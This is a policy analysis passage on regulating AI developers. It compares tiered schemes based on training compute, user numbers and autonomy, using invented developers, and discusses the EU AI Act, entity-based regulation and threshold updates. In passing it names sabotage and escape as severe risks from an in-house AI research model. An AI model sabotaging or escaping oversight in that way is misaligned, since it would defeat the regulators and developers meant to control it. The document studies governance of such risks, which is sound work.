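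Human comparison results are the best candidate for sharing. A rat study covers one substance and perhaps a few close relatives, but once professionals have attempted a task, testers can compare every later model with their results. If developers split the $1.2 million human comparison across 15 models a year, each would pay $80,000 per model, and the smaller developer's total testing cost would fall from 18% of its training cost to 5%.

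The shared test tasks would have to stay secret, because a model that had seen the answers in training would score too well. An independent body could hold them, replace some each year and charge developers according to revenue. It would also have to keep looking for dangers the tasks don't cover, since otherwise every developer would miss the same ones.

An AI developer that runs its own tests owns the results, so filing them in the EU, California and New York should cost little if the authorities accept the same evidence. The cost rises if each authority requires a different test or format. European chemical companies already have this problem, because complying with REACH generally does not save them work in other countries.

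Businesses that rely on another company's dossier are more exposed. Many companies in Britain that had already paid for data had to negotiate again to use them under a nearly identical law. An AI law could prevent this by requiring that access to a base model's dossier cover every jurisdiction where the business sells its product. Authorities could then share the full evidence with one another, and each could still order an extra test if it had a specific concern.

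## Combining compute, users and autonomy in one scheme

Training compute can flag a dangerous model before anyone uses it, user numbers indicate how many people a fault could affect, and autonomy describes how much a system does before anyone checks. A law that used all three would need a rule for turning three scores into one set of duties. An invented scheme with four tiers shows how much depends on that rule:

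| Tier | Training compute | Monthly users | Autonomy | Evidence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^23 FLOP | 100,000 | Acts, but a person approves each step | Registration and basic data |
| 2 | 10^24 FLOP | 1 million | Acts unsupervised for up to an hour | Standard capability tests |
| 3 | 10^25 FLOP | 10 million | Acts unsupervised for up to a day | Outside evaluation and an exposure assessment |
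| 4 | 10^26 FLOP | 100 million | Acts unsupervised for longer | Full risk report, which the regulator reviews before release |

A model below these levels is in tier 0, and its developer has no duties under the scheme. For autonomy, tier 0 means the model answers questions but takes no actions. The duties are cumulative, as in REACH, so the developer of a tier 3 model must also meet the duties of tiers 1 and 2.

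Five invented developers score as follows:

| Developer | Compute | Users | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab: 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 300 million users, agents that work alone for up to a day | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| App company: a small distilled model of 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, 60 million users, answers only | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Open-weight developer: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, agents that work alone for up to an hour | 3 | Unknown | 2 |
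| Research company: an unreleased model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP that does AI research for days at a time | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| University: 10^21 FLOP, 200 users, answers only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### One measure, the average or the highest tier

If the law used compute alone, the app company would not even have to register. If its users asked 20 million questions a day, the earlier failure rate of one in 100,000 would mean 200 dangerous answers a day, and the company would not have to provide evidence about any of them.

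If the law used only user numbers, the research company would have to provide as little evidence as the university, and nobody could say which tier the open-weight developer was in. If it used only autonomy, it would again miss the app company. It would also put a chatbot that could explain how to make a pathogen in tier 0, as long as the chatbot took no actions itself.

The other rules use all three scores. The last two columns show a split rule, which uses different measures for different kinds of harm:

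| Developer | Average, rounded | Highest tier | Split: frequent harms | Split: rare, severe harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| App company | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Open-weight developer | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | Unknown | 3 |
| Research company | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| University | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There is a reasonable argument for the average. Risk depends on both hazard and exposure, and each step in compute or users is a tenfold increase. Ignoring rounding, and with C for compute and U for users:

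compute tier + user tier = (log₁₀ C − 22) + (log₁₀ U − 4) = log₁₀(C × U) − 26

Averaging these two tiers therefore ranks models by their compute multiplied by their number of users. This would rank them by risk if compute measured hazard and the number of users measured exposure.

The argument fails for the research company. Its model has almost no users, but what the model does can affect everyone who uses its successors. The zero for users lowers its average to 2.67, which rounds to 3, so no regulator reviews its risk report. Adding more measures can lower the average further. If the law also scored revenue and the company had none, its average would fall to 2 and it would not need an outside evaluation either. Averaging also means that the app company only has to register and submit basic data.

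Taking the highest tier covers all five, but it can require the wrong evidence. The app company would need outside evaluation for every danger, including pathogens and hacking. At the prices assumed earlier, one outside red-teaming exercise costs $360,000, nearly three times the roughly $130,000 the company spent on its own training run.

Under the highest-tier rule, a developer can also easily increase its duties by accident. If a student at the university left its model running as an agent over a weekend, the autonomy score would rise to 4, and the university would have to produce a full risk report on a model with 200 users. Each added measure also puts more developers in the top tier. If each of the three measures put 10% of models there, and the scores were independent, 27% of models would be in the top tier. Real scores are correlated, so the increase would be smaller.

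### A different measure for each kind of evidence

Under the split rule, user numbers determine how much evidence a developer must provide about frequent harms, such as bad medical advice. The higher of the compute and autonomy scores determines how much the developer must provide about rare, severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon.

The app company would then test for medical errors, political slant and emotional dependence, and outsiders would check that work, but it would not have to hire pathogen specialists. The research company would not have to report on medical advice, but it would have to report fully on matters such as sabotage and escape. The scheme's wording would also need to change, because a review "before release" would never happen if the research company never released its model. The law would have to require the review before the company first used the model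 in its own research.

The split also makes the open-weight developer's missing user count less of a problem. The developer owes tier 3 evidence on severe harms however many people use the model. For frequent harms, the regulator could rely on the previous model's usage figures until hosting companies report their numbers.

The split seems the best of these rules, but it needs corrections. The university would still be in tier 4 for severe harms because of its weekend agent. The law could avoid this by counting autonomy only for models above 10^23 FLOP, but it would miss a small specialised model that runs a power station. Rules for particular uses would probably cover that model better.

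The app company's zero for severe harms is also doubtful. Meyers and colleagues argue that a small model distilled from a large one probably inherits its risks. They note that the Commission's guidelines treat a distilled model as part of the original if the same developer made both, but not if another company distilled it. Developers of identical models could therefore have different duties. A law could instead start the distilled model in the original's tier for severe harms and move it down if standard tests found no dangerous abilities.

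The alternative is to count the computing that produced the teacher's text, which would move the app company to tier 2 for severe harms. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objects that developers rarely use all the text they generate and cannot isolate the computing behind the part they keep. Inheriting the teacher's tier avoids that calculation, but the regulator still needs to know which model was the teacher.

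User numbers also somewhat affect the risk of severe harms. If one person in 10 million would try to build a weapon, the app has six such users and the large lab has 30. But one may be enough for a disaster, so the model's abilities matter more than the difference between six and 30.

The drawback of the split is its complexity. It has 25 possible outcomes even before any corrections, while the highest-tier rule has five, from tier 0 to tier 4. It also requires someone to verify three figures for each developer instead of one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a recent open letter in which three civil society groups warn that the most demanding duties in the AI Act already rest on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including figures for compute.

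### Designation under the AI Act

The AI Act already allows the Commission to consider several measures together, using judgement instead of a formula. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those the threshold is meant to catch. It can do so on its own initiative or after a scientific panel alerts it.

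In making such a decision, the Commission must consider the criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, and the model's input and output types. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also mentions business and end users and the level of autonomy. All three of the invented scheme's measures therefore count, but none has a fixed weight.

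The large lab and the open-weight developer would qualify on compute. So would the research company if the Act covers its in-house model, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that such models are out of scope. The app company's model is harder to designate. Popularity is one of the criteria, and the app has 60 million users, but the Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. That definition makes it hard to designate a model for popularity alone. A small model that gives bad medical advice may have no such capabilities, and if its compute is below 10^23 FLOP, the Commission might not even consider it general-purpose.

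Individual decisions also take staff. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If each decision needed three people for four months, the unit could complete 36 a year only by doing no other work. At that rate, deciding on a hundred candidates would take nearly three years.

The main legal objection to an overall assessment is uncertainty. A developer can calculate its compute before training and know which duties will apply, but it cannot calculate the result of an overall assessment. More detailed criteria would reduce this uncertainty, but *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had made developing them a lower priority for the year.

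Legislators considered a more predictable combination during the 2023 negotiations, when the Council of the EU circulated a compromise text that would initially have classified models by training compute and number of business users. The final Act kept a compute figure in Article 51 and moved business users to the annex. The Commission may be able to bring users back into the main test, because *Recital 111* allows thresholds to take account of how many users a model may affect.

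Meyers and colleagues expect the compute threshold to matter less as the AI Office gains experience. They think it helped get the system started, but that the number of developers will probably stay small enough for closer assessment. In EU merger control, by contrast, they think simple thresholds remain useful because cases come from the whole economy. Their prediction that numbers will stay small is plausible for developers but less so for models, since forecasts put more than a hundred models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

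Under the EU AI Act, it is easier to add a model to the systemic-risk category than to remove one. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can avoid the category only "exceptionally", by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. This resembles the highest-tier rule, since a low score on another measure does little to offset a high score on compute.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

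Any combined scheme must define what it sorts into tiers, because the three criteria apply to different things. Compute is measured for a model and user numbers for a service, while autonomy depends partly on the settings a customer chooses. A lab whose chatbot switches between three models therefore has no single set of scores for compute, users and autonomy.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company, so that nobody would have to decide whether an update had created a new model. Its sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a developer might have to report regularly on new capabilities in all its models, and whenever it made a decision likely to add major capabilities or risks.

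They also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. In one of their examples, a company has a highly capable agent that knows no dangerous biology and a weaker model that does. Each might pass its own tests, but the two together could be dangerous. Other risks come from the organisation itself, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a thief stealing a powerful training method. The invented scheme would miss all of these risks because it requires evidence one model at a time.

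Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Medicines normally stay the same after they leave the factory, so regulators can assess them product by product. Chemicals are more like medicines in this respect. If the comparison with banks is right, REACH's separate dossier for each substance is a poor model for at least part of what a frontier developer should report.

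A company could try to stay under the spending threshold by splitting itself into smaller firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that corporate and banking law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers below the threshold. At the chip prices assumed earlier, the invented open-weight developer spent about $28 million to train its model, so its total spending could be far below the $1 billion threshold. The rule would probably miss the app company too. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that for dangerous models behind the frontier, "we do not have any very good answer."

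A law can also combine a company measure with a model measure. A developer's duties then depend on its lower score if the law requires both, or on its higher score if either is enough. California's SB 53 imposes its fullest duties only on developers that meet both a compute and a revenue threshold, so the research company would escape them if it were funded by investors and had no revenue. A rule that applied above either 10^26 FLOP or $1 billion in research spending would include it.

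American legislators are nevertheless moving towards California's version. Maldonado reports in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to match California's wording, dropping its coverage of distilled models and a test based on the cost of compute. An Illinois law and a draft federal bill use the same definition. Companies gain one rule for several states, but New York loses the specific coverage of distilled models it had planned.

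The US executive branch is considering another company-based design, a self-regulatory organisation that all frontier developers would have to join. Lawfare describes a version whose rules would be legally binding on members, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Such a body could change its evidence requirements faster than a legislature could, but critics fear that the industry would capture it or that its rules would stifle development.

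Company and model rules could also apply together. A large developer could file one report on its security, staff controls and internal use of AI, and attach test results for each model or service according to the split rule. Smaller developers would have to file only the test results, so the app company and the open-weight developer would still be covered.

### Keeping the thresholds up to date

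Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported revising the threshold along with giving developers a way to contest their classification. A year later, the consolidated text of the Act still set the threshold at the original 10^25 FLOP.

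In its submission, industry asked for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If the invented scheme raised its tier 3 threshold to that level, the open-weight developer would drop to tier 2 and no longer owe an outside evaluation for severe harms. The number of models above the higher threshold would not stay small for long. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

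Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, define frontier models by their capabilities and update the definition regularly. This would cover efficient small models, but no one could tell whether a developer was required to test a model until someone had tested it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a trigger based on dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for them.

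The industry submission also describes capability tests as the best measure in principle. But it says benchmarks go out of date quickly and offer little legal certainty today, so it proposes the tests as an optional alternative to compute. A developer with that option would choose whichever measure put it in the lower tier.

A single compute threshold cannot both fall as training becomes more efficient and rise with the largest models. A scheme with several tiers can do both:

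- **Tier 2**, which requires fairly cheap standard tests, could fall with efficiency. If efficiency doubled every year, its threshold would go from 10^24 FLOP to 1.25 × 10^23 in three years.
- **Tier 4**, which requires the regulator's time, could stay at a tenth of the largest training run. If that run grew from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 10^27.

After that rise, the large lab's model would move down to tier 3 for severe harms, which still requires an outside evaluation. Its 300 million users would keep it in tier 4 for frequent harms. However, tier 3 would fill up with former frontier models, so outside evaluators would have more work each year.

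The other measures would become outdated more slowly. The law could set user thresholds as a share of the population, as the Digital Services Act does. As agents get faster, they do more in an hour, so a count of unreviewed actions would stay useful for longer than a count of hours.

Frequent changes to compute thresholds make it harder for developers to plan. The regulator could reduce this problem by publishing new thresholds once a year and holding each training run to those in force on the day it begins. If the regulator published nothing, a formula in the law could update the thresholds automatically, which would avoid the kind of stalled review that has left REACH's lowest tonnage band unchanged.
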